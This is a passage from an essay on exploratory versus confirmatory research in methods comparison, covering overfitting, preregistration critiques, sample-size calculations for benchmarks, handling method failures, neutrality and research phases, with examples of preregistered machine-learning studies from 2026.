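The best reply is about overfitting, which is how Hitchcock and Sober (2004), whom Rubin and Donkin cite, explained the advantage of prediction. A researcher who knows the results can make her account of them so elaborate that it fits the noise as well as the pattern. In the simplest case, she explains A's lead on *n* datasets with a linear regression that has *k* coefficients, and the noise has variance *σ*². If the regression includes everything that matters, its average squared error is expected to be

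*σ*²(1 − *k*/*n*) on the old results, and *σ*²(1 + *k*/*n*) on new results from similar datasets.

With 60 datasets and 3 coefficients, a model's expected squared error is 0.95*σ*² on the old results and 1.05*σ*² on new ones. Adding 17 irrelevant characteristics of the datasets changes these to 0.67*σ*² and 1.33*σ*², so the larger model fits the old results better but predicts new ones worse.

A reader who knows that the researcher used 20 coefficients can correct for that number, and then she learns nothing more from knowing when the researcher proposed the hypothesis. But if the researcher tried 20 characteristics and mentioned only the three that worked, the reader will correct for too few. A successful prediction would have shown that the hypothesis was not just fitting the noise in those results. On this view, the date has no value of its own, but it is useful evidence when readers can't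 see how a researcher built a hypothesis.

Rubin and Donkin answer that a hypothesis deduced from independent theory can't overfit a result that plays no part in the deduction, and that a contrived deduction will look bad next to a simpler one. This answer works for the theorem, because few theorems apply and their conditions are exact, but it works much less well for the informal reasons people usually give for a method's success. As in the earlier example of large and small datasets, a researcher can often find such a reason whichever way the results turn out. The reason she gives need not be circular, but a reader who doesn't know that she had another one ready for the opposite result will give it too much weight.

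### When the unplanned test is the better one

Rubin and Donkin argue that particular unplanned tests can be more convincing than planned ones, though not that they usually are. In their clearest example, a researcher plans to compare the self-esteem of men and women with a five-item questionnaire. She finds that answers to one item don't agree with the rest, probably because of a mistake in its wording. If she leaves out the faulty item, her test is unplanned but better than the one she registered.

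Something similar can easily happen in a benchmark. Suppose a team finds that one of its datasets includes the correct answer among the inputs, so every method scores nearly 100%. The team should drop the dataset, even if it had planned to use it. This decision is safe because the fault has nothing to do with which method wins. Dropping a dataset because the team's favourite method crashed on it would be much less safe.

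Unplanned tests also let researchers check rival explanations that nobody had thought of, and let reviewers propose analyses, as one did in the coin study. These are good reasons to run unplanned tests alongside planned ones, but they don't count against planning. Rubin and Donkin point out that advocates of preregistration have never prohibited unplanned tests.

Their other arguments are more speculative. They suggest that researchers who register a prediction become too attached to it, and that readers give a theory credit for a lucky guess. They acknowledge that the evidence for the attachment comes from research on people in general, not scientists, and that they can't estimate how much either bias matters.

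They also argue, following Dellsén, that a researcher who can adapt her hypothesis to the data has less reason to fake the data. This may be true of a psychologist who would happily publish a finding in either direction, but it's hard to see how it applies to the inventor of an algorithm, who wants the algorithm to win and won't be satisfied with a hypothesis that explains why it lost.

### Too many flexible theories

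Szollosi and Donkin (2021), in *Arrested Theory Development*, argue that psychology's failed replications are better explained by an abundance of flexible theories than by a failure to separate exploration from confirmation. In their view, a good theory is hard to vary. It explains what it is supposed to explain, fits with other good theories, and can't easily be adapted to explain anything else. They want researchers to criticize theories more through argument, and doubt that reforms of method will help.

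The case against relying on dates can be set out as a dilemma:

1. If a theory is hard to vary, anyone can work out what it predicts, so nobody needs a dated record of the prediction.
2. If a theory is easy to vary, a researcher can derive many predictions from it and register any one of them. A success then says little for the theory, and after a failure she can adjust it.
3. So in neither case does registering a prediction do much to test the theory.

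This is a good argument about theories, but research on methods often tests claims that don't depend on a theory. "A misclassifies fewer patients than B on datasets of this kind" can be true even if nobody knows why. If it turns out to be false, the likely reason is that somebody picked the best of several noisy comparisons or chose favourable conditions. A better theory of why A works would not necessarily have prevented that, but a dated plan would at least have fixed which comparison counted.

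Szollosi and Donkin's recommendation is still useful because researchers can reject some bad methods by argument before running any experiments. For example, a line of algebra shows that AINET will usually behave almost exactly like the elastic net.

Research on methods also includes theorems, which are theories that are extremely hard to vary. Suppose a proof shows that a 95% confidence interval contains the true value 95% of the time under certain conditions. If the interval contains it only 90% of the time in a large simulation under those conditions, there is a mistake in the proof or the code, whether or not anyone predicted that result.

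### Is the field ready for strict tests?

Some people accept the distinction but think their field isn't ready for the confirmatory half. According to Lange and colleagues, this view is common in psychology, where Fife and Rodgers, among others, argue that researchers lack the background theory to specify hypotheses in advance. *Spending Less Time on Hypothesis Testing* (2020) similarly warns that forced early testing is counterproductive when researchers have no sound "derivation chain" from the theory to the test, and recommends other kinds of research to supply what is missing.

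A small calculation shows why the chain matters. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that her theory about why a method works is right. To get from the theory to a prediction, she needs five further assumptions, such as that the code is correct, the settings are suitable and the datasets have the feature that the theory is about. Each has an independent 80% chance of being true. Assume for simplicity that the prediction comes true only if the theory and all five assumptions are right. If the theory is right, the prediction still fails with probability 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67, so after a failure the chance that the theory is right is

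(0.5 × 0.67) / (0.5 × 0.67 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.40.

Her test was strict, but she learned almost nothing from it. If each assumption had a 99% chance of being true, the same failure would reduce the theory's chance of being true to about 5%. Exploratory work on the code, settings and datasets can therefore be more useful for evaluating the theory than an early test.

Lange and colleagues reply that confirmation does not require strong theory. Late-stage (phase III) drug trials are the standard example of confirmatory research, yet doctors sometimes have no strong theory of why the drug should work. The trials are possible because earlier phases have given researchers some idea of which dose to give, which patients might benefit and how large the benefit might be.

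The reply succeeds because a drug trial tests an outcome. Testing whether patients who take a drug live longer doesn't require a long chain of assumptions about the mechanism, and neither does testing whether A makes fewer errors than B on these datasets. The maturity argument is much stronger against tests of *why* a method works, because those tests depend on the whole chain, and a negative result could mean that any part of it is wrong.

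Lange and colleagues also concede that research on methods is not fully mature, even in the medical sense, because too little of the preparatory work exists. They use a scheme by Heinze and colleagues and assign phase I or II to papers that introduce a method and evaluate it for the first time. A field that mostly publishes such papers has done little to prepare for phase III.

Strobl and Leisch, whom Lange and colleagues quote, doubt that researchers should look for the best method for a particular collection of datasets at all, partly because it is hard to define the population of datasets to which the answer applies. This objection counts against general claims such as "A is better than B", whether or not researchers planned the comparison. It counts less against a narrow claim about, say, the datasets that one hospital network produces each year, because researchers can sample from those.

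### Exploration is more than looking through data

Other critics focus less on confirmation than on how the distinction treats exploration. In *Toward a More Accurate Notion of Exploratory Research (And Why it Matters)*, Feest and Devezer make three complaints about the account given by Wagenmakers and colleagues. It defines exploration by the absence of a prior hypothesis, as if theory couldn't guide it. It allows invalid statistics, which Wagenmakers and colleagues call "wonky", as long as the researcher labels the result exploratory. It also allows selective reporting under the same label, although exploring a territory normally means covering it thoroughly. Feest and Devezer compare exploratory research to an Arctic expedition, which nobody would send out without a plan or reliable equipment.

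Devezer and colleagues had made a related point in 2021, that someone who misuses statistics for long enough can find endless patterns in one dataset, nearly all of them worthless. They call such a pattern a "kinkus", the statistician I. J. Good's word for a pattern that has almost no chance of having an explanation.

In Feest and Devezer's account, exploratory researchers systematically vary the conditions of an experiment or model in an area where they aren't yet sure which concepts apply. The account explicitly includes computer simulation. A researcher can even test a definite hypothesis about how a model behaves and still be exploring the thing the model represents.

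This sense of exploration fits simulation studies very well when a researcher varies the sample size, the noise and the number of variables to find out where a method breaks down. It also gives readers a reason to object to a study that reports only the conditions in which the new method performed best. Calling that study exploratory would not excuse it, because exploration in this sense should also cover the conditions in which the method does badly.

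A defender could reply that Wagenmakers and colleagues only needed a word for analyses that can't count as tests, and that a narrow word does no harm. Feest and Devezer anticipate this reply and answer that the narrow meaning encourages people to explore badly, because it doesn't separate a promising search from a random one. They are right that exploration needs its own standards, but they say little about what confirmation requires, only that an honest researcher's data can confirm a hypothesis without preregistration. Honesty may not be enough, because researchers who let the data guide their choice of analysis, a problem known as forking paths, are usually honest too.

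Exploratory research still has few standards. Gelman (2016), in *Thinking more seriously about the design of exploratory studies*, observed that statistics textbooks mostly cover power calculations under "design", and these help only indirectly with a study not meant to estimate or test anything. *Exploratory analysis and the expected value of experimentation* offers one possible standard, that a good exploratory analysis shows how much a researcher could expect to gain by running an experiment on a particular hypothesis. This would suit research on methods, where researchers can often estimate roughly what the next experiment will cost.

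### Are the labels worth keeping?

Some psychologists would replace the labels "exploratory" and "confirmatory" with a fuller description of each study, covering how the researchers reasoned, whether they wanted to explain, predict or describe, and what they did to check that the findings generalise. One reason is that the labels conflate how much theory went into a study with how well its researchers guarded against chance findings. The two can differ greatly in machine learning, where a team with no theory can try 40 algorithms, pick the best, and get a fair estimate of its accuracy from data not used to train or choose it.

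A fuller description of an analysis is better than a label wherever there is room for it. But readers often want to know only whether the results could have shaped the claim they are supposed to support, and they can learn that from a one-word label on the analysis. Labels do harm mainly when people apply them to a whole paper or treat "exploratory" as an insult, since researchers then have a reason to hide their exploration.

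In *exploratory data analysis and confirmatory data analysis are the same thing*, Andrew Gelman objects that both kinds of analysis check a model by comparing the real data with data the model could have produced. A significance test does this with a number and an explicit model, whereas a researcher reading a graph compares by eye, often with a model that is only in her head. She still needs that model, because a pattern can surprise her only if she expected something else. Gelman advises researchers to make the model as explicit as possible.

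Suppose a researcher plots a method's errors against dataset size and thinks she sees a curve. She can generate 19 more plots from a model in which size makes no difference, mix the real plot in among them, and ask a colleague to pick the odd one out. If size makes no difference, the colleague has a 1 in 20 chance of picking the real plot, so this procedure is a significance test at the 5% level.

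However, this works only if the colleague hasn't already seen the real plot. Exploratory and confirmatory analysis can use the same calculation, or even the same picture, and still differ in what people knew beforehand. A commenter on Gelman's post similarly argued that points on a graph may suggest a straight line or a wave, and that exploration helps the analyst decide which of these models to consider. Gelman's argument is about techniques of analysis, so it does not conflict with a distinction based on when researchers fixed their hypothesis and design. His own work on forking paths depends on that distinction.

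### When new data cost little

Several of these arguments assume that data are hard to replace. The psychologist with the faulty questionnaire can't easily survey her participants again, so she has to choose between a bad planned test and a good unplanned one. A researcher who finds a comparable mistake in a small simulation can correct it, write a new plan and rerun everything the same afternoon. She therefore has little need for the corrections that Devezer and colleagues describe, or justification for relying on an unplanned test.

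If a researcher chose the conditions of a simulation study because her method did well in them, rerunning it with new random numbers won't help, so "use the data only once" is the wrong rule to worry about in such studies. She needs to justify the conditions without relying on the earlier results, or have somebody else choose them.

The ease of generating data also strengthens one of Rubin and Donkin's points. In a survey that takes a year, a plan filed before the first interview is good evidence that the researcher didn't know the answers. But if a simulation takes ten minutes, she could have run the whole study the day before she filed the plan. The filing date then proves very little, so readers have to judge the study by its contents, as Rubin and Donkin recommend. They can ask why she chose those conditions and run her code under others, which is a better check than most psychologists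 can offer their critics.

Real datasets are scarce, researchers have often published results on them, and those results may have influenced a new method's design. Nobody can correct for decades of choices by thousands of people, so the worry about overfitting fully applies. It also applies to experiments that are too expensive to repeat, such as training a large language model. In both cases, a researcher often has only one chance to make a prediction before she knows the answer.

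## What does a confirmatory comparison of methods require?

Suppose a researcher believes that method A is better on small medical datasets. Before she can test this claim, she has to define each vague word precisely enough for other people to check. For example, "small" could mean 50 patients or 5,000. She also has to specify the method she is comparing A with.

Eimer and colleagues, whose guidelines come from the COSEAL research network, suggest four checks for a hypothesis. It should build on what the field already knows, it should be clear and simple, the researchers should have the resources to test it, and some possible result should refute it. They advise against words such as "possibly" and "could". Lange and colleagues found no protocol templates for research on methods like those for clinical trials, so they drew up a list of items for a protocol to cover. If the rival is B, a standard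 form of logistic regression, their list might lead her to these choices:

| Item | Choice made in advance |
|---|---|
| Population | Datasets on patients with a yes/no outcome, held in one named public repository on a fixed date |
| Inclusion rules | 100–500 patients; at least 20% in the rarer outcome group; under 30% of values missing; one dataset per hospital or study; none that suggested the hypothesis or helped anyone develop A |
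| Rivals | B as the main rival, and a rule that always predicts the commoner outcome as a reference |
| Tuning | 100 randomly chosen settings for each method, compared on training data only |
| Primary measure | Error rate in tenfold cross-validation, which predicts each patient once from a model fitted to other patients |
| Smallest difference that matters | 1 percentage point |
| Number of datasets | 73 |
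| Failed runs | If A gives no answer within an hour, use B's answer |
| Decision rule | A wins if its average lead is significant in a paired t-test at the two-sided 5% level |

Her hypothesis is now that A has a lower average error rate than B on datasets that meet these rules. Another team could reasonably pick a different repository or measure, and their study would be just as confirmatory if they also made their choices in advance.

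### Which datasets to include

Nießl and colleagues point out that many benchmark studies do not report how the researchers searched for or selected datasets, which suggests that some had no clear rules for doing so.

Boulesteix, Wilson and Hapfelmeier (2017), in *Towards evidence-based computational statistics*, compare benchmarks with clinical trials, treating datasets as the patients and methods as the treatments. They consider it reasonable to exclude a dataset that is too small to measure performance reliably, too large to analyse in a reasonable time, of poor quality, or outside the setting that interests the researchers. In some cases they also accept excluding datasets that researchers expect to suit their method badly, provided that the paper states the rule clearly and limits its conclusions to datasets that satisfy it. They object to making up such a rule after seeing the results.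 They recommend a flowchart, like those in reports of clinical trials, to show which datasets the researchers excluded and why.

Eimer and colleagues add that the datasets should be of mixed difficulty. If both methods get nearly every patient right, or neither does better than chance, the comparison can't show a difference.

The rule of one dataset per hospital or study is there because related datasets tend to favour the same method. Suppose the researcher used 70 datasets from 14 hospitals, five from each, and A's leads on two datasets from the same hospital had a correlation of 0.3. Her 70 datasets would then carry only as much information as

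70 / (1 + 4 × 0.3) ≈ 32

independent ones.

### Rivals, tuning and the primary measure

Eimer and colleagues recommend including a simple, well-known baseline as well as strong competitors. Boulesteix and her co-authors liken a method that does no better than chance to a placebo. If only 5% of patients have a disease, a rule that always predicts "healthy" has an error rate of 5%, so a 5% error rate is no evidence that a method is good. In the protocol above, the rarer outcome affects at least 20% of patients, so always predicting the more common outcome would have an error rate of at least 20%. For rarer outcomes, the protocol would need another measure.

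She also has to name one primary measure, as researchers do in drug trials. She can still report running times and other measures of accuracy, but she can't use them to support the hypothesis if the error rate contradicts it.

Eimer and colleagues want every method to perform as well as it can, and they ask researchers to tune all methods with the same procedure and budget, over a range of settings that includes the defaults. Boulesteix and Eugster suggest choosing settings by standard practice. The first approach shows what a method can achieve and the second shows what most users will get, so the choice depends on whom the study is for. Equal budgets can still tune some methods more thoroughly than others, because a hundred attempts are plenty for a method with one setting but cover only a small part of the possibilities for a method with six.

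Boulesteix and Eugster propose choosing the rivals by rules such as "methods that researchers have used in at least three applied studies", followed by a more or less random choice among the methods that qualify. More rivals make a claim of superiority harder to establish. If A is truly better than each of three rivals and the study has an 80% chance of showing this for each, its chance of showing it for all three could be as low as 0.8³ ≈ 51%. The protocol therefore names B as the only main rival, and any comparisons with other methods would be exploratory.

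### How many datasets are needed

For each dataset, take B's error rate minus A's. Let *δ* be the true average of these differences and *σ* their standard deviation across datasets. With *n* independent datasets, the observed average has a standard error of *σ*/√*n*. The test declares a winner if the observed average is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For an 80% chance of reaching this threshold, the true average has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it:

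*δ* = (1.96 + 0.84) · *σ*/√*n*, and therefore *n* ≈ 7.85 · (*σ*/*δ*)².

| Spread across datasets (*σ*) | *δ* = 0.5 points | *δ* = 1 point | *δ* = 2 points | *δ* = 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 283 | 71 | 18 | 8 |
| 5 points | 785 | 197 | 50 | 22 |
| 7 points | 1,539 | 385 | 97 | 43 |

The researcher expects a spread of 3 points and wants to detect a difference of 1 point, so she needs 71 datasets. Estimating *σ* from the same results adds about two more, which gives the 73 in her protocol. The bottom right entry matches an example by Boulesteix, Wilson and Hapfelmeier, who calculate that 43 datasets are needed to detect a difference of 3 points when the spread is 7. They describe that spread as common for classifiers that use gene-activity data.

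Studies with only a handful of datasets, which are common, can reliably detect only large differences. With five datasets and a spread of 3 points, the formula gives a detectable difference of

3 × √(7.85/5) ≈ 3.8 points.

Even this is too optimistic, because five datasets give a very poor estimate of *σ*. With a t-test, which accounts for that uncertainty, the true difference has to be about 5 points.

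In *A Statistical Framework for Hypothesis Testing in Real Data Comparison Studies*, Boulesteix, Hable and colleagues (2013) examined three fairly neutral comparisons of classifiers for gene-activity data, which used 6, 7 and 11 cancer datasets. They concluded that studies with the usual 5 to 10 datasets are substantially underpowered.

They also ran their own benchmark on 50 datasets, using one classifier with different numbers of genes. Using 10 genes instead of all of them lowered the average error rate by 3.6 points, and the reduction had a spread of about 10 points across datasets. Using 20 genes instead of 10 lowered it by 0.9 points, with a spread of about 2. Judging by their test statistics, a researcher would need about 65 datasets to detect the larger difference and 27 to detect the smaller one, if the true values equalled these estimates. Similar methods tend to do well and badly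 on the same datasets, so even a small difference between them can be easy to detect.

The spread has two sources. A's true lead varies from one dataset to the next, and each measurement of it contains error. In the notation of the 2013 framework, simplified,

*σ*² = Var(true lead) + average Var(measured lead | dataset).

Suppose a dataset has 200 patients and the two methods disagree about 10% of them. The measured lead has a standard error of roughly √(0.10/200), or 2.2 percentage points. If the true leads have a standard deviation of 2 points across datasets, the measured leads have a standard deviation of √(2² + 2.2²) ≈ 3 points. Even if the researcher could measure every lead perfectly, she would still need 7.85 × 2² ≈ 32 datasets, so running the methods many more times on five datasets can't make up for having too few.

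She can estimate the spread from earlier comparisons or, as Boulesteix and her co-authors suggest in the 2013 report, from a pilot study on a few datasets. But an estimate from a small pilot is very uncertain. If ten pilot datasets show a spread of 3 points, the 95% confidence interval for the true spread runs from about 2.1 to 5.5, so she could need anywhere from 34 to 236 datasets. To address this, she can recalculate the spread partway through, as some clinical trials do, while somebody else keeps the names of the methods hidden. If her protocol allows it, she can then add datasets without knowing which method is ahead.

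Computing time is unlikely to be the obstacle with datasets this small. Ten folds, 100 settings and five inner splits for tuning require 730,000 model fits for two methods on 73 datasets, which would take a single processor about eight and a half days at one second per fit. Finding 73 suitable datasets may be much harder. If only 40 meet her rules, the smallest difference she can detect is about 1.3 points. She can accept that or widen the rules, provided she decides before she sees any results.

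### What a win would mean

A significant lead isn't necessarily one that matters. With 73 datasets and a spread of 3 points, the 95% confidence interval extends 0.7 points on either side of the observed average. If A leads by 0.8 points, the interval runs from 0.1 to 1.5. A has won under the decision rule, but its true lead may be well under the 1 point that the researcher considers worthwhile. Her protocol can say in advance how she will describe each outcome:

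| 95% confidence interval for A's lead | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Entirely above 1 point | A is better by an amount that matters |
| Entirely above 0, but not above 1 | A is better, perhaps by too little to matter |
| Includes 0 and stays between −1 and 1 | Any difference is too small to matter |
| Entirely below 0 | B is better |
| Anything else | Undecided |

The stronger conclusions need larger differences or more datasets. With 73 datasets, she would have an 80% chance of the first outcome only if A's true lead were about 2 points. If the methods were equal, she would have only about a 60% chance of concluding that any difference is too small to matter, and she would need about 95 datasets to raise this to 80%. A researcher testing whether two methods perform similarly therefore needs a larger study than one who only wants to detect a 1-point lead.

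### When a method gives no answer

Failed runs are common, but few papers mention them. Wünsch, Herrmann and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the handling of method failure in comparison studies*, cite a review in which only 12 of 85 applicable articles reported how often methods converged. They argue that the two usual remedies, leaving out the affected datasets and filling in a score, are wrong in most cases.

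Suppose A fails to give an answer on the hardest fifth of the datasets. B has an accuracy of 60% on those, and both methods have an accuracy of 85% on the rest, so B's overall average is 80%. If the researcher leaves out the hard datasets for A only, A appears to lead by 85% to 80%, even though it never did better than B on any dataset. If she leaves them out for both methods, the two tie at 85%. But B's score then depends on where A fails, and it would change again if she added a third method that fails elsewhere.

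Filling in a score when a method fails treats the failure as missing data. Wünsch and colleagues object that a missing value is one that exists but nobody recorded, such as the weight of a patient who skipped an appointment. When a method fails, there is no accuracy to recover, and the failure itself is the result. They make an exception for runs that the researchers stopped early but users would have let finish.

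They recommend asking what a user would do when a method fails. Most people would try another one, so a study can evaluate the whole procedure, "use A if it works, otherwise use B". In the example, this procedure would be 80% accurate, the same as B alone, so there would be no reason to start with A.

Using a fallback is similar to filling in scores. Boulesteix, Wilson and Hapfelmeier suggested in 2017 giving a failed method the score of the reference method, which produces the same number as switching to the reference method. But to justify a fallback, the researcher has to argue that users would really make that switch. A fallback also favors the method that fails, since A can't lose to B on a dataset where B's result is used for both. She should therefore also report how often A failed. Counting these ties also shrinks any average lead. If A failed on one dataset in ten and led by an average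 of 1 point on the rest, its overall lead would be 0.9 points, and the formula would give about 80 datasets instead of 71.

Wünsch and colleagues also advise researchers to find out why a method failed. Its developers may have warned against using it on that kind of data, in which case researchers should exclude the method, or the data may be too extreme to occur in practice. This is good advice, but some of these remedies change the study after the failures have appeared, so researchers running a confirmatory study should apply them during the pilot.

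### Is there a population to generalise to?

The 2013 framework gives a precise meaning to the claim that A is better than B:

E[*ε*(*N*, A, *Φ*)] < E[*ε*(*N*, B, *Φ*)].

Here *Φ* is the process that generated a randomly drawn dataset, *N* is the dataset's size, and *ε* is a method's average error rate over samples of that size. The expectation E averages over all the datasets that the researcher might have drawn, but this definition doesn't specify which datasets those are.

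The lack of a clear answer is one reason why Strobl and Leisch (2024) doubt that "which method is best?" is the right question. A simple case shows how serious the problem is. Suppose A leads by 3 points on datasets with many missing values and trails by 1 point on the others. If *q* is the share of datasets with many missing values, A's average lead is

3*q* − (1 − *q*) = 4*q* − 1.

A is better on average if more than a quarter of the datasets are of the first kind, and worse if fewer are. So the question of which method is better has no answer until somebody decides what the mix should be, however many datasets a researcher collects.

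Boulesteix, Wilson and Hapfelmeier explain that datasets are hard to sample at random because there is usually no register of them. Repositories, software packages and personal contacts each provide only a selection. It also isn't clear what counts as one dataset, since researchers can split, merge and preprocess them. *Methodology of Algorithm Engineering* (2023) likewise describes random sampling as ideal but often not feasible with real-world data. In *Benchmarking in cluster analysis*, Van Mechelen, Boulesteix and colleagues (2018) add that whether several datasets belong to the same class depends on which of their characteristics a researcher cares about.

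One reply is to narrow the claim. The researcher's protocol refers to datasets in one repository on one date, so she can list them all and draw 73 at random. Her conclusion will then apply to that list. She must judge whether it also applies to the next hospital's data, just as a doctor must judge whether a trial's results apply to a patient who would not have qualified for it. Trials rarely enrol a random sample of all patients either.

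She could also ask when A is better instead of whether it is. For example, she could predict that A's lead is larger on datasets with many missing values. In the case above, this prediction holds for any mix of datasets, as long as the leads within each group stay the same. In 2013, Boulesteix and her co-authors suggested studying such questions by comparing subgroups defined in advance or by modelling a method's lead as a function of the datasets' characteristics.

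Predictions of this kind can take many datasets to test. To detect a difference of *δ* between the average leads in two equally large groups, a researcher needs about 2 × 7.85 × (*σ*/*δ*)² datasets in each. If the difference is 1 point and the spread within each group is 3, that is 142 per group, or four times as many in total as the simple comparison needs. The example's difference of 4 points, however, would need only about ten per group. Large differences are also the most useful to know about, because they can reverse the choice of method.

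The objection therefore probably defeats the original claim about "small medical datasets", but not a test on a listed collection or a prediction about when A works. The t-test still assumes the datasets are independent draws from a larger population, so if she used every dataset on the list instead of a sample, the p-value would refer to a hypothetical population of similar datasets. Boulesteix and Eugster would prefer many comparison studies by different teams, combined in meta-analyses. This helps if the teams don't all take their datasets from the same repository.

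### How to make a comparison more neutral

Boulesteix and Eugster require a neutral comparison study to have comparison as its main purpose, to have neutral authors, and to choose its measures, methods and datasets in a rational way. Boulesteix and Eugster also regard neutrality as a matter of degree. For example, someone who published a new method six months ago is less neutral than someone who has used several of the methods as a consultant and studied three of them in earlier papers.

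A protocol doesn't fully protect a study from its authors' preferences, because two people can follow the same protocol and still differ in how hard they look for bugs.

Boulesteix, Wilson and Hapfelmeier suggest a form of blinding for this problem. A colleague replaces the methods' names with letters and removes error messages that would identify them. If one method does unexpectedly badly, the team doesn't know whose method it is when deciding whether to look for a bug. The team can also agree not to inspect the datasets with surprising results until it has settled the main analysis, so that nobody is tempted to drop them. Blinding won't always work, because a specialist may recognise a method from its running time or typical mistakes.

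*Phases of methodological research in biostatistics* (Heinze, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2022) proposes dividing the work among different people. In a simulation study, one person would generate the data, another would run the methods, and a third would evaluate the results. If the person running the methods doesn't know the true values, she can't adjust a method until it finds them, for example by comparing a clustering algorithm's output with the true groups.

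Bringing in experts on the rival methods deals with the problem of unequal skill, but it can create another. Suppose each expert runs only her own method, with these error rates in the cells marked "own":

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Expert on A | 20% (own) | 21% |
| Expert on B | 23% | 22% (own) |

A appears to be 2 points better than B only because the expert on A gets better results with either method. When both experts run both methods, each method has an average error rate of 21.5%. Boulesteix and her co-authors therefore recommend that experts also run the methods they know less well, if the aim is to separate the effect of the method from that of the person using it. They add that a study with ordinary users may give a different answer, because inexperience worsens the results of some methods more than others. As an example of experts working together, they cite a comparison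 of splines and fractional polynomials, two ways of fitting curves, by a team that included specialists in both.

### Which studies should come first

A protocol like the one for method A depends on what earlier studies have found about the method. Heinze and colleagues divide research on a method into four phases, modelled on those of drug development, and illustrate them with Firth's correction. In logistic regression, the usual estimates can become infinite when some combination of variables predicts the outcome perfectly, which statisticians call separation. Firth's correction keeps the estimates finite by changing the fitting procedure. The last column below is not part of their scheme.

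| Phase | Aim | Work on Firth's correction | Suitable kind of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Show by reasoning or proof that the method is valid and promising | A 1993 paper on reducing the bias of estimates | Mostly theory |
| II | Show that people can use it with caution in a limited setting | A 2002 paper proposing it as a solution to separation | Mostly exploratory |
| III | Find out whether it works safely in many settings and how it compares with other methods | Studies in 2016 and 2017 of small samples and rare outcomes | Confirmatory, once there is enough to plan with |
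| IV | Understand when to prefer it and when not to | A 2018 paper on the causes and control of separation | Both |

The test of method A belongs in phase III. Phase II studies would have shown how large a lead to expect, how much it varies, and how often A fails. Wünsch and colleagues also use these phases to decide how to handle failures. In an early study, researchers can change a method's implementation to learn when it works, but in a late study they should respond to failures as users would.

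Phase IV needs both exploratory and confirmatory research because one of its aims is to find situations in which a method fails. Researchers have to search for these situations, but once they think they know the cause, they can predict where else the method will fail and test the prediction. Heinze and colleagues observe that machine-learning researchers often publish examples that make a method fail, while in biostatistics such examples tend to appear only in papers that use them to argue for a new method.

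Heinze and colleagues say that the definitions need more work before they can be used to classify studies reliably. The scheme is also in tension with the advice to narrow the claim, because phase III calls for a wide range of settings. A single test on 73 datasets from one repository can't cover that range. Several such tests could, if each had its own population and hypothesis, but this would take far more work than most methods now receive. In a small pilot survey of four statistics journals, Heinze and colleagues found that phase I papers dominated in one journal and phase II papers in the other three.

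## Does registering a study in advance work in machine learning?

Preregistration lets readers compare a study with its plan. If a researcher promised to judge two methods by their error rates on 73 datasets and her paper reports balanced accuracy on 41, readers can see the change and ask about it. A plan also makes it harder for her to believe in hindsight that she expected whatever she found.

Registering a plan in advance doesn't reveal bugs in the program that carries it out, though. Xu and Chen (2026), in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, describe an automated search for a better "harness" (the prompts, token limits and parsing rules around a language model). The search found an improvement that held up on a second set of questions, but later audits revealed that the program had been sending the model the correct answers as part of the conversation. The second test couldn't reveal this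 because it used the same program, and registering that program in advance would have left the bug in place. Xu and Chen then ran a preregistered study in which they deliberately inserted six defects, one at a time. Repeating the evaluation with the same defective program reproduced the distortion in 9 of the 20 cases they could evaluate.

### Why a date proves less than in a clinical trial

The registration date of a short simulation proves little, as Pawel and colleagues concede, because a researcher can run the simulation first and register it afterwards without anyone else having a record of it. A drug company can't easily do this with a trial. It has to recruit patients and follow them for months or years, and hospitals and ethics committees keep their own records.

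When a researcher tries out comparisons before registering one, the harm depends on which data she uses afterwards. Suppose she secretly tries 12 versions of a comparison between two equally good methods, registers the most favourable one and then repeats it. Her risk of a false alarm returns to 5% if she uses newly simulated data, although she may still have picked conditions that suit her method. The risk can be as high as 46% if she reuses the same public datasets, the same as if she had registered nothing. Registration is therefore most useful when the final test uses new data.

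### Early attempts

The machine-learning conference NeurIPS hosted workshops on preregistration in 2020 and 2021. They followed the model of registered reports, in which reviewers assess a protocol before any results exist. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) contrasts this approach with a lighter template for predictive modelling that Hofman and colleagues proposed in 2023. Researchers who use the template write down their question, variables, training and test data, transformations, performance measures and baselines before they touch the test set. Siepe and colleagues published a template for simulation studies in 2024.

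Reviewers of a registered report can improve the design before the study is run, whereas a preregistration template needs no approval and relies on the researcher to follow it. In *Readable Is Not Steerable*, Modgil (2026) deliberately chose a protocol that was not reviewed in advance, but added technical safeguards.

### How researchers did it in 2026

Modgil asked whether small neural networks that learn to predict the flow of a fluid organise their internal states around physical quantities. He ran three registered studies. In the second and third, his code loaded the test data only if the final evaluation script was running and the registered plan was unchanged. He also recorded a hash of every trained network before the test. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if even one character of the file changes.

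Modgil labels every result in the paper as confirmatory, exploratory or post hoc, where post hoc means that he chose the analysis or interpretation after seeing the results. The first study did not support its hypothesis, and the other two partially supported theirs.

In the third study, he looked for "dials", directions in a network's internal state that change one property of the output and leave the rest alone. By his rule, three of five newly trained networks had a dial for the shape of the flow, fewer than the four he had required. He noticed afterwards that all five had one if meeting either of two rules counted as a success. He reports this result but doesn't count it towards the verdict, because it gives each network two chances to pass.

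The bar of four networks out of five was a crude test, because a rule that works in 80% of networks would miss it about 26% of the time. Registration stopped Modgil from lowering the bar, but five networks were too few to be informative.

The second study shows why new data alone may not be enough. The networks Modgil used during exploration would have passed one of the registered tests on the sealed data, but newly trained networks failed it.

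Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, studied how a small language model learns a grammatical rule and then loses it. In one run, the model correctly continued "Sue cried because" with "she" in 94% of test cases early in training, and in almost none later. The paper lists all 42 registered predictions, of which 22 passed, 12 failed and 8 were unscoreable because a measurement or an intervention had failed a validity check. One edit to the training data damaged unrelated abilities, so Li and Sreedhar voided the verdict even though their prediction would have been correct.

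Readers can compare the registered document with the ledger to check that no failure was omitted. The number of passes is less informative, because some predictions are much easier than others. Li and Sreedhar point out that one of their perfect results, a strict ordering of four points, would occur by chance one time in 24.

They also trained three extra models for a later replication, registered predictions about them, and say they have never evaluated the models. Outsiders can't verify this claim, but the code and configurations are public, so another team could train the same models and score the predictions itself.

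Most of these researchers used Git, a system for recording versions of files. Each saved version has a date, but the date comes from the clock on the researcher's own computer, which she can change. Li and Sreedhar write that readers can verify from the released files that each prediction came before its data. This claim is too strong unless someone else recorded the dates.

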